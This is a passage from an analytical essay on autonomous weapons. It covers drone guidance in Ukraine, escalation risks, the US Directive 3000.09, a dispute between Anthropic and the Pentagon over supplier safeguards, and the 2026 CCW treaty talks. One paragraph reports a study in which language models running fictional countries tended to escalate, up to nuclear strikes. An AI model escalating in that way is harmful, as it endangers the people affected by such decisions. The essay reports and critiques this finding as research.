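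Speed also matters to the attacker. CSIS reports that an FPV pilot's signal can lag by two to three seconds, during which a lorry moving at 15 metres per second travels 30 to 45 metres. Software on the drone can follow the lorry without this delay. This is an argument for automating guidance but not target selection, because the drone needs to react quickly only after the pilot has chosen the lorry.

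The Fourth Law told CSIS that it hoped to protect trenches from enemy FPV drones by stationing small sentry drones in front of them. The sentries would detect an approaching drone, take off and ram it. If a soldier had to approve each launch, they could be too slow to stop the attack. The sentries might destroy some Ukrainian drones by mistake, but they would not be aimed at people.

### Numbers

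Ukraine has far fewer soldiers than Russia and is building about half a million FPV drones a month. CSIS describes removing soldiers from direct combat as the Ukrainian military's central objective. Software helps partly by shortening training. Operators can learn to use automatic functions in half an hour to a day, while learning to fly manually takes much longer. Bondar's interviewees also said that a guided attack often needs one or two drones, while an ordinary attack needs eight or nine.

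Steering takes much more of a pilot's time than choosing a target. Suppose each flight lasts 20 minutes and the pilot needs one of those minutes to examine the target and decide. One pilot can then complete three flights an hour. If software does all the flying and a person makes only the decision, that person can handle up to 60. Letting the machine choose the target as well would save only the remaining minute of the person's time per flight.

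That minute becomes a bottleneck if hundreds of drones reach their targets at once, and a person who makes 60 decisions an hour may start approving everything, as some of the analysts described earlier did. The army could assign more people to the decisions and still need far fewer than it would to fly every drone by hand. But each drone would need a working link when it finds a possible target, so large numbers of drones combined with jamming make a better case for letting machines choose targets than large numbers alone.

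The most ambitious military argument for autonomy involves swarms, groups of drones that coordinate their own attacks. In early 2025 CSIS found that Ukrainian forces had tried them only in small experiments. An operator can't follow what every drone in a large swarm is doing, but could still choose the swarm's targets beforehand.

### Precision and safety

"Precision" can mean hitting the object the weapon was aimed at, or aiming at the right object. The evidence from Ukraine mostly concerns the first. ZIR System, a Ukrainian company, says its software can hit within about 90 centimetres of the intended point. But CSIS found that precision was generally not very high, and that soldiers expected a guided drone to hit a tank or trench but not a particular weak point on it. An engineer in the Nemesis brigade said the TFL-1 was excellent at following vehicles but had trouble locking on to a human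 figure.

A drone that reliably reaches the vehicle its pilot marked may spare people nearby because it is less likely to crash somewhere else. However, the pilot can't call it off once the link is lost. Reliably reaching a marked target also doesn't show that the software would choose targets better than the pilot, so Arkin's hope that machines would obey the law better than soldiers needs separate evidence.

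Keeping soldiers out of danger is a strong reason to use robots, but remotely operated robots already provide most of that protection, as in the attack near Lyptsi. Autonomy can also protect the operators, since a drone that flies in radio silence sends no signals that might reveal where its crew is hiding. A crew could get the same protection by choosing a fixed target, such as a bunker, before launch and letting the drone fly to it on its own.

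### Weapons that look for their own targets

Except in missile defence, these arguments mostly support weapons that guide themselves to a target a person has picked. The main exception is an attack on a moving target too far away for a reliable link to an operator, such as a supply lorry 150 kilometres behind the front. A planner can't know at launch where the lorry will be when the weapon arrives.

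Ukraine seems to have such a weapon in the Hornet, an American-made loitering munition with a range of more than 200 kilometres. Nick Brown, a weapons expert, told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area and use AI to direct them onto military targets "as they find them" (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). In September a defence source said Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*).

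These accounts are hard to reconcile with the defence ministry's statement that a human still makes the decision to strike. Operators may confirm targets by video when they can, or the ministry may count the order to launch as the decision. Neither account establishes how many Hornets selected a target while nobody was watching. If even a small fraction of the 10,000 did, Ukraine has used autonomous weapons on a considerable scale.

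Distance alone doesn't make autonomy necessary. The Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone that attacks oil refineries, can reach targets more than 1,250 kilometres away. An operator usually steers the final approach, and one operator told CSIS that he receives a 15-to-20-page plan for each mission. A refinery doesn't move, so analysts can choose it and study it for as long as they like.

Brown said the Hornet's makers trained its software on thousands of hours of footage of Russian military equipment. That should help it recognise a missile launcher, but probably not a civilian lorry that the army has borrowed. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that an error during a 200-kilometre flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians. So the military case for letting a machine choose its targets is strongest on roads that soldiers and civilians share, where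 the legal case is weakest. The exception is missile defence, where both cases are strong.

### Machines that react to each other

Automatic defences are useful because they react quickly, but that speed can also start a fight that neither side wanted. In a comparable case from finance, American share prices collapsed on 6 May 2010 and largely recovered within about half an hour. US market regulators found that one firm's automated sale of futures had helped to start the fall, and that high-speed trading programs then bought and resold the same contracts among themselves. Futures prices steadied after the exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds.

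Something similar could happen at sea. Suppose two rival navies each program their ships to shoot down any drone that comes within a kilometre, and to fire at whatever attacks their own drones. Both rules look defensive, but if wind blows one drone off course, the ships could be firing at each other before either admiral hears about it. A stock exchange can halt trading, but no equivalent body could stop both navies. The fighting would be slower than automated trading, since missiles take seconds or minutes to arrive and ships run out of them, whereas trading programs can act thousands of times a second.

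The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, explored this danger in a wargame described in its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. Players represented the United States, its allies and their opponents in a future crisis in East Asia, and decided how much autonomy to give their imaginary weapons. Some players gave their weapons more autonomy to show resolve. The machines' speed then led to unintended escalation. The game illustrates how this might happen, but a single exploratory game cannot establish how likely it is.

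In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) used a game without human players, so they could repeat it many times. A language model ran each of eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from actions that ranged from sending messages to launching a nuclear strike. All five models tested tended to escalate. But the models are now old, and they were making government decisions, such as whether to invade, that a ship's automatic gun cannot make. The results are therefore better evidence against taking a chatbot's advice in a crisis than against automatic defences.

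Armies can reduce the danger by letting a machine shoot down an incoming missile but not fire back at whoever launched it. This keeps most of the defensive benefit and leaves the decision to retaliate to a person, who may have several minutes to make it.

### Cheap software and armed groups

Azhnyuk's guidance module costs $50 to $100. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies build on free software and publicly available images, and that an opponent can copy their hardware within weeks. This helps a country under invasion, but it could also help an armed group with little money and few trained pilots.

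The companies encrypt their software to make copying slower. One widely used system, the VGI-9, also requires a PIN before each mission, so someone who captures the drone can't easily use its targeting. These measures protect a particular product better than the idea behind it.

Armed groups have attacked people with remotely operated drones for years, so autonomy would not give them an entirely new ability. It would make jammers less useful for protecting a stadium or an airport, and might let a few people launch many drones at once. A group that doesn't care whom it kills also needs far less accurate software than an army that has to avoid civilians, so the technical difficulty of telling fighters from civilians is little protection against such a group.

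### Competition and the cost of restraint

Russia is also building drones that steer themselves. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that Russian developers say can strike by itself after an operator has chosen the target. Auterion's chief executive likewise said that humans would always select the targets, according to Euromaidan Press' *FT*. There is good evidence of a race to improve guidance, but less evidence of a race to let machines choose their own targets.

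Weapons under human control can develop into weapons that choose their own targets. A drone with target lock may need only new software to start searching for targets. The Fourth Law told CSIS about a five-step plan that starts with guidance in the final approach and later adds automatic target recognition. Eventually a pilot would just launch the drone and mark a point on the map. Incentives can speed up this change. Hubina reports that Ukrainian soldiers earn extra points, which they can spend on equipment, for each confirmed strike with a TFL-1. Soldiers earn these points for using guidance, but an army could just as easily reward strikes in which nobody had to approve the target.

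President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could be leading decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). If each army expects this of the other, each has a reason to remove human approval first, and neither can easily check whether the other has done so.

If an army gains by loosening human control over its weapons whatever its rival does, a promise of mutual restraint won't hold without a penalty for breaking it. If it gains only when its rival has loosened control too, both might keep people in charge as long as each could verify what the other was doing. The danger of accidental escalation makes the second case more likely between countries at peace, since neither wants to start a war by mistake, but it restrains countries already at war much less.

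Supporters of autonomy reply that restraint by one side alone weakens that side, which in Ukraine would be the country that was invaded. In the earlier example, an army that gave up target lock against a strong jammer would need 4.5 times as many drones for each hit. Few critics ask armies to give up target lock, since a person has already chosen the target. Giving up weapons that search for their own targets would weaken an army less overall, but the effect could still be serious, because lorries that a Hornet doesn't find may deliver shells that kill Ukrainian soldiers.

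That is a strong argument against demanding that Ukraine ban such weapons while Russia builds them, but a weaker one against limiting where they search and what they may attack, because some limits also serve the army that accepts them. A munition that mistakes a harvester for a launcher is wasted, and one that strays may kill its own side's troops. Limits that protect only civilians in enemy territory are harder to defend on these grounds. An army that expects no similar restraint from its enemy has to accept them for moral and legal reasons, or because a government that supplies its weapons insists on them.

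## Who sets the limits: governments, suppliers and the Geneva talks

Before a government can insist on limits for the weapons it supplies, it has to decide what its own forces may use. The United States did this in 2012 with a Pentagon policy called Directive 3000.09, which it revised in 2023. The directive requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons but does not ban any.

### The American directive

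The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires three officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts, and three to approve it again before it goes into service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research at the development stage and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

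Before development, the officials check that the design allows people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The weapon must also finish its attacks within the time and area its users intend. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator for instructions. Before it enters service, testers must try it under realistic conditions, including the countermeasures an enemy might use, lawyers must review it, and engineers must show that they can reprogram it quickly if it doesn't work as intended.

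The directive sets no maximum error rate. It calls for "acceptable levels" of unintended engagements, and states that this doesn't mean the lowest possible risk, which an army could achieve by never firing. That is reasonable, but it leaves the officials to choose what Simpson and Müller call the tolerance level, and the directive doesn't require them to publish it.

Mines and cyber weapons fall outside the directive altogether. Four kinds of weapon fall within it but need no senior review:

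- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend a base, or a vehicle or ship with people on board, against attacks that are very fast or very numerous, provided they fire only at objects
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles, again only against objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by disrupting their electronics

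The Phalanx gun is exempt from both approvals when its crew supervises it, because it defends their ship against missiles. A drone with target lock is exempt if it can't search for a new target. A munition like the Harpy would need both approvals. A sentry gun that fired at people by itself would also need them, because the directive's exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only weapons used against objects. This distinction only affects whose approval a weapon needs, so an army could still use the sentry gun if the officials agreed.

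The line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is less clear than the list suggests. Just Security's *The Pentagon's autonomous weapons definitions don't need an overhaul* points out that some weapons can operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict how soldiers use them. The directive addresses part of this problem by requiring approval for weapons that have both modes and forbidding commanders to use or modify a weapon in a way that requires approval unless they have it. But the exemption depends on how the department intends a weapon to function, whereas the definition the expert group adopted in Geneva depends on what the weapon can do.

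The deputy secretary of defense can waive the whole review in cases of urgent military need. Congress now requires the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver.

It is hard to judge how strict the review is, because the Pentagon doesn't discuss individual cases. According to Human Rights Watch's *Review 2023 US policy autonomy weapons systems* (2023), no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review as of 2019, seven years after it began. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials were still refusing in October 2023 to say which weapons they had reviewed. The review may have discouraged people from proposing autonomous weapons, or nearly everything they proposed may have been exempt. Congress has since required yearly reports on the approval and deployment of these weapons until 2029, but they go to its defence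 committees and the public may never see them.

Breaking Defense found that the 2023 revision made the policy longer and clearer, with a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews, but added no major new limits.

### Whether the directive changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and told the Pentagon to review the text every year. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. CSIS wanted a broader definition of an autonomous weapon, which would treat the whole chain of software from finding a target to striking it as a weapon in its own right. That definition could cover systems like Maven, which propose targets but don't fire.

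Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, worried that a quick rewrite of Directive 3000.09 would endanger American troops and their allies. In *Final Gallego Letter Directive 3000.09*, Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how he would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or weakened commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

The deadline passed, and the 2023 version still seems to be the latest one public. The Pentagon may have issued a new one without announcing it, although the law requires it to tell the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change.

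US officials had already approved a revision of the military's targeting doctrine in April 2026 without disclosing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. According to the revision, the military currently keeps a person in the loop but expects to move to systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it. The revision adds that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

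The official may be right about current practice, but the directive doesn't guarantee it. It allows approved autonomous weapons, and supervised defensive ones that need no approval, to select and engage targets without further human input.

The directive requires weapons with AI to follow the department's principles for responsible AI. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined how well ten AI projects followed those principles. Some were weapons and others were tools for tasks such as processing surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten officials surveyed said their projects' requirements did not align with the principles. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project after deployment.

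The ten officials' projects are a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage. The GAO's finding about staff is harder to dismiss. The Pentagon had authorised ten posts for the group that teaches these principles to the rest of the department, but only three were filled in February, and the GAO thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the others.

Hegseth wants to buy and use such systems faster. In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a target of October 2027 for the command's first operations. Despite its name, the command would deal with uncrewed machines in general, many of which humans pilot remotely.

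### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies that supply the software can also try to set limits. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, did so in its dealings with the Pentagon.

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth told his department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. In February and March the Pentagon took what the association calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

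Anthropic was willing to do some military work. The Maven targeting system included Claude when the war with Iran began on 28 February. A supplier can forbid fully autonomous weapons and still have its model in a system that may propose targets faster than people can check them.

The June memorandum went against suppliers who want to keep such safeguards. LexBlog's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says contracts must ensure no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The government has therefore made its position against Anthropic a general rule for buying AI for national security.

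There is a good case for letting suppliers set some limits. The maker of a product often knows best where it fails. A language model that summarises intelligence well may be poor at telling a rocket launcher from a crane lorry, which gives a maker who knows this a reason not to sell it for that purpose. Makers may also share the blame. Johnson argued that people who build and launch a program are responsible for the risks they take, and it would be odd to hold a company responsible for a risk it had no right to decline.

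One argument against letting suppliers set the limits is that nobody elected them. A company's limits may also depend on who runs it, and an army that buys from several companies could end up with incompatible rules. Relying on a system that its supplier could switch off during a battle would also be dangerous for soldiers.

That last point is the government's best. It is a reason to forbid suppliers from holding remote off-switches, but it doesn't support the government's demand that a company sell its model for every purpose. A company can state in its contract which uses it excludes, and the army can then plan accordingly or buy from someone else.

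"Any lawful use" is also less of a limit than it sounds. American policy allows autonomous weapons, and lawyers disagree about what the law of war requires of the people who launch them. In practice, a use will count as lawful if the department's lawyers accept it. The directive adds some protection, but a department can rewrite its own policy, and the Pentagon is now under orders to do so.

Elected legislators would be better placed than a company or the department to decide which weapons a country should never use. A US Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026, but they are not yet law. Until there is a law, a supplier's refusal is most convincing when it concerns what the product can't do reliably. A company that objects on moral grounds can avoid taking part, but it probably can't prevent the weapon, because a competitor may be willing to supply the software.

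### From principles to a draft text

American law would not bind Russia or China. Binding them would require an international agreement, which governments have mostly sought in the CCW's expert group.

The 11 principles the group adopted in 2019 were a modest start. They established that the law of war applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. But they were not legally binding and did not identify any weapon that an army must not use.

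Much of the later discussion has concerned a "two-tier" approach, which would forbid some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Governments that agree on this structure can still disagree widely, because its effect depends on which weapons they forbid. The German foreign ministry would forbid fully autonomous weapons that are completely beyond human control, according to HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, a copy of a report by the German technology site heise online. Hardly any army wants such a weapon, so armies would give up very little under this ban, though it might still be useful if someone later wanted one.

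The ICRC would forbid more. Its first proposed ban covers autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict. This rule would probably outlaw a munition that kept learning during its mission, because its user could not know what criteria it would use to choose a target an hour after launch. But predictability is a matter of degree. Nobody can predict exactly where an artillery shell will land, but gunners know roughly how far shells scatter. A workable rule would have to specify what users must be able to foresee, such as the types of object the weapon may strike and how often it makes mistakes.

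The other proposed ban covers weapons that target people. In a working paper for the expert group's last session, the ICRC (2026) proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly". The word "used" extends the ban to a munition that was designed to find vehicles but has been given a target profile for people. The word "directly" presumably leaves out the crew of a tank, although it is harder to exclude them from the moral argument against machine killing.

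For the remaining weapons, the ICRC would allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature. The following four cases show how much this adds to the German version:

| Weapon and target | German foreign ministry | ICRC |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun firing at missiles | Regulated | Allowed within limits |
| Munition searching for radars | Regulated | Allowed within limits |
| Munition searching for pick-up trucks that fighters use | Regulated | Forbidden |
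| Sentry gun firing at people by itself | Regulated, if people keep some control | Forbidden |

The German column depends on what "beyond human control" means, and a strict reading might also forbid the last two weapons. The ICRC's rules are easier to apply because they depend mainly on the target. But the rules are harder for armies to accept, since they would forbid some attacks that the law now permits, such as an attack on enemy soldiers in an empty desert.

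### What the expert group agreed and what it cut

The expert group spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026, working on a text that its chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. It adopted its report by consensus in September 2026. Presenting the report to a preparatory meeting a week later, he described five main parts, according to an automatic United Nations transcript:

1. a definition of the weapons
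2. a statement that the law of war applies to them, with related prohibitions and rules
3. a requirement of control and human judgement
4. measures to reduce risks at various stages of a weapon's life
5. measures on responsibility and accountability

The report does not make any of this binding. The group's mandate was to write the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so they could end up in a treaty or a political declaration, or never be adopted. That probably made agreement easier, because a government that opposes a treaty can accept a sentence about human judgement if it can still oppose making it law later.

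Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for insisting on changes that weakened the text. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Among other things, the group cut the text's references to predictability, traceability and ethics.

The loss of an explicit predictability requirement is less serious than it looks if people must still be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects, as In den Bosch said, because a commander can hardly anticipate the effects of an unpredictable weapon. But an explicit requirement would have been an easier basis for the first ban the ICRC proposed.

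Traceability is harder to infer from the rest of the text. Requiring it would have pushed armies to keep records that investigators could use to work out what a weapon did and why. Without such records, nobody can establish whether a munition chose its own target on a particular day, or which of five teams raised its error rate. A general duty to hold people accountable helps little if the evidence is missing.

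Removing the reference to "ethical considerations" left military obligations unchanged, because the reference would not by itself have forbidden anything. But it also removed the only acknowledgement in the text that an attack might be lawful and still wrong. That is the Holy See's main point, and a government that wants to ban weapons that target people will probably have to rely on that argument.

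The group also narrowed the text from all applicable international law to the law of war alone. Human Rights Watch had wanted to keep the broader wording because it included human rights law. The change may make little practical difference, because the CCW deals with weapons in armed conflict anyway. But it confirms that rules on police use of autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens would have to come from elsewhere.

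Some governments that were generally pleased with the result still saw other gaps. France listed matters that were missing or needed more work, including legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters, and standards for testing. The United States also wanted more time on the review of modifications. Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on how to exercise judgement and control.

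### The review conference of November 2026

The expert group asked the CCW's review conference to endorse the elements and to decide by consensus what the group should do next.

By then, many states supported a treaty. Human Rights Watch counted 76 in favour of moving to negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament. The ICRC, quoted by Anews, describes the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument.

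A vote for a General Assembly resolution commits a government to little, and some of the 163 governments that voted in favour might hesitate over a particular treaty text. The 70 parties had made a more specific commitment, but they make up only about 55% of the CCW's members, and the convention works by consensus.

Governments' own statements at the September meeting, and the German foreign ministry's comment after the conference, show a wider range of views than a division into supporters and opponents:

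| State | What it asked for |
|---|---|
| Austria | Negotiations on a protocol, because another mandate for discussion would settle nothing |
| South Africa | A clear mandate to negotiate, but only within the CCW |
| Switzerland | A binding instrument, possibly combined with political commitments |
| France | Preferably negotiations, but any mandate that could win consensus |
| Germany | Ready to negotiate a binding protocol, but open to another mandate |
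| Britain | A mandate with broad support that builds on the report |
| China | A mutually acceptable mandate, reached by consensus |
| India | More deliberation, and exchanges on how states apply the agreed elements |
| United States | A mandate of several years, with more meetings and voluntary exchanges of practice |
| Russia | A new mandate for the group, but no new restrictions |

The conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November and ended at about five in the morning on Saturday 21 November. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama called for a protocol within a year. The United States proposed non-binding recommendations instead of a treaty. Heise online reported that it also wanted the next stage of work to last five years.

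Russia's representative, Konstantin Vorontsov, told the conference that existing international law fully applies to these weapons and does not need to be adapted. He wanted governments to agree on terms, examine how the existing rules apply and ensure human control.

Russia also used the consensus rule to obstruct the conference's other business, and the whole conference came close to failing. Every five years the parties are supposed to review how well states are carrying out the existing protocols, including those on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Heise online reported that Russian objections prevented this review, and that Russia and the United States both opposed extra consultations on incendiary weapons. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, regretted that procedural disputes had prevented the review while civilian casualties were rising.

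The compromise gives the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend its legal force, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The conference's president, Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak. He expected the group to clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can regulate.

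Nakamitsu called the mandate a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted governments to finish a treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity, and the campaign Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down".

The choice of verb probably matters less than the consensus rule. Even if the conference had agreed to negotiate a treaty, Russia or the United States could have rejected the result in 2028. Doing so would have been more awkward, though, because a state that agrees to negotiate a treaty at least accepts that one may be necessary. Under the actual mandate, a delegation can help write the text for two years and then argue that the text should remain a set of recommendations, without contradicting anything it agreed to.

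The two-year limit is the supporters' clearest gain. It is much shorter than the Americans wanted, and the German foreign ministry called the end-of-2028 deadline important.

### Whether existing law is enough

Russia, the United States and Israel have somewhat different reasons for resisting a treaty. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Kommersant that the United States relies on testing, legal review and procedures for using weapons. Israel stresses that whether a weapon is lawful depends on where and how people use it, not just on its autonomy. All three think the technology could make attacks more precise.

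They all argue that the law of war already applies to every weapon, and that an attack that fails to distinguish civilians from soldiers is illegal whether or not a machine chose the target. They conclude that a new rule would either repeat existing law unnecessarily or forbid attacks that are otherwise lawful, in which case states would give up a military advantage without protecting anyone the law doesn't already protect.

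Governments do not agree on what the existing law requires, which is a problem for the first half. Some lawyers think a person must assess each strike at the time, others accept an assessment before launch, and Jensen doesn't think the assessor has to be a person. A treaty could settle this. Without one, each state reviews its weapons according to its own reading of the law, which is what Austria meant when it warned of "a myriad of national approaches". A more detailed rule would therefore be useful even if it only spelled out what most lawyers think the law already means.

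As for the second half of the dilemma, arms treaties often forbid things that the general law would allow. A soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy soldier, but a CCW protocol forbids using a laser weapon designed to blind him permanently. States also wrote a protocol on mines although indiscriminate attacks were already illegal, partly because the general rules did not specify where to lay mines or when to remove them. The dilemma would count against these agreements too, but few of the governments that use it would want to abandon them.

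A ban on using weapons that choose their own targets against people would prevent some lawful attacks, and that loss would matter to an army at war. Whether the ban is justified despite this depends on how often such weapons would mistake civilians or surrendering soldiers for targets, and on how much weight one gives to the moral objection. The argument that existing law is sufficient doesn't settle either question.

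Kozyulin worried that rules aimed at "killer robots" might also cover highly automated weapons already in use. The expert group's definition covers some of these weapons, including the Phalanx, but the ICRC's proposed bans would not apply to missile defences. This concern is a good reason to draft the bans carefully.

A weak treaty could also do harm, because an army might claim that meeting its mild requirements was enough even where existing law demanded more. Panama guarded against this in September by insisting that nobody may interpret the agreed elements in a way that conflicts with existing obligations. Any final instrument would need a similar clause.

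### Consensus or a treaty outside the CCW

The states most likely to build autonomous weapons, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, belong to the CCW, so a rule they accepted would cover a large share of the world's military power. South Korea and South Africa warned in September that moving the talks elsewhere would divide efforts. But any member state can block a proposal it dislikes, so supporters of a treaty may spend two more years improving a text that one delegation then rejects.

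Governments have bypassed this obstacle before. When the CCW did not produce a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, a group of willing states negotiated one through the Ottawa process. The Oslo process did the same for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area. The largest military powers stayed out of both treaties.

Georgia Hinds, a legal expert at the ICRC, told heise online that it is wrong to wait until every state joins. She argued that disarmament treaties create norms and a stigma that affect states outside them, influence exports and send signals to industry. Kozyulin cites the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 as a counterexample. He thinks that governments adopted it in haste and that it changed little in practice. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, an expert on internet governance who observed the Geneva talks, doubted that anything would change while the leading AI powers believed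 they could win the race.

The record of the cluster munitions treaty partly supports both sides. Many countries destroyed their stocks, and several manufacturers left the business, but the stigma seems to have been strongest in countries that felt safe. Russia and Ukraine, which never joined, have both used cluster munitions in their war, and in 2023 the United States, also outside the treaty, supplied them to Ukraine. Lithuania withdrew in 2025 because it feared a Russian attack.

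It might be weaker for autonomous weapons. Investigators can recognise a cluster bomb by its remains, but a drone's wreckage does not usually show whether its software or its pilot chose the target. A government accused of breaking the rule could say that an operator had approved the strike. A ban on targeting people would be somewhat easier to police than a general rule on control, since a manufacturer that advertises automatic attacks on soldiers reveals what its product is for.

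The effect on industry might be greater, though, because these weapons depend on software, cameras and chips from many companies. A treaty could forbid companies in member states from supplying parts for prohibited weapons. Companies like Anthropic, when accused of imposing private rules on an elected government, could then answer by pointing to a law, at least in countries that joined.

The CCW also offers a route that does not require its usual consensus at the start. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains that under Article 8 of the convention, any state or group of states can propose a new protocol. If a majority of the parties (at least 65 of the 128) agree, the UN must convene a conference to negotiate it, and states outside the CCW may attend. In September, Panama suggested exploring this option.

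Seventy parties have said they support negotiations, which is enough for a majority. But some of them might not agree to begin over the objections of Russia and the United States, and the proposal would fail if only six changed their minds. South Africa wants negotiations but might hesitate because it also wants to keep all the major powers in the process. Even if a majority called a conference, it might not be able to control how the participants made decisions. If they chose to work by consensus, they would face the same obstacle again.

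Waiting until 2028 also has a drawback, because armies are buying these weapons now, and a government finds it harder to give up a weapon once it has trained soldiers to use it and built its plans around it. But a treaty written in 2027 without the main military powers would not remove the weapons from those powers' arsenals. The supporters could prepare an Article 8 proposal while the expert group works, and submit it if the group's draft adds no prohibition to existing law. That would put some pressure on the states that prefer recommendations, because they could no longer keep the subject in the expert group just by refusing to agree.
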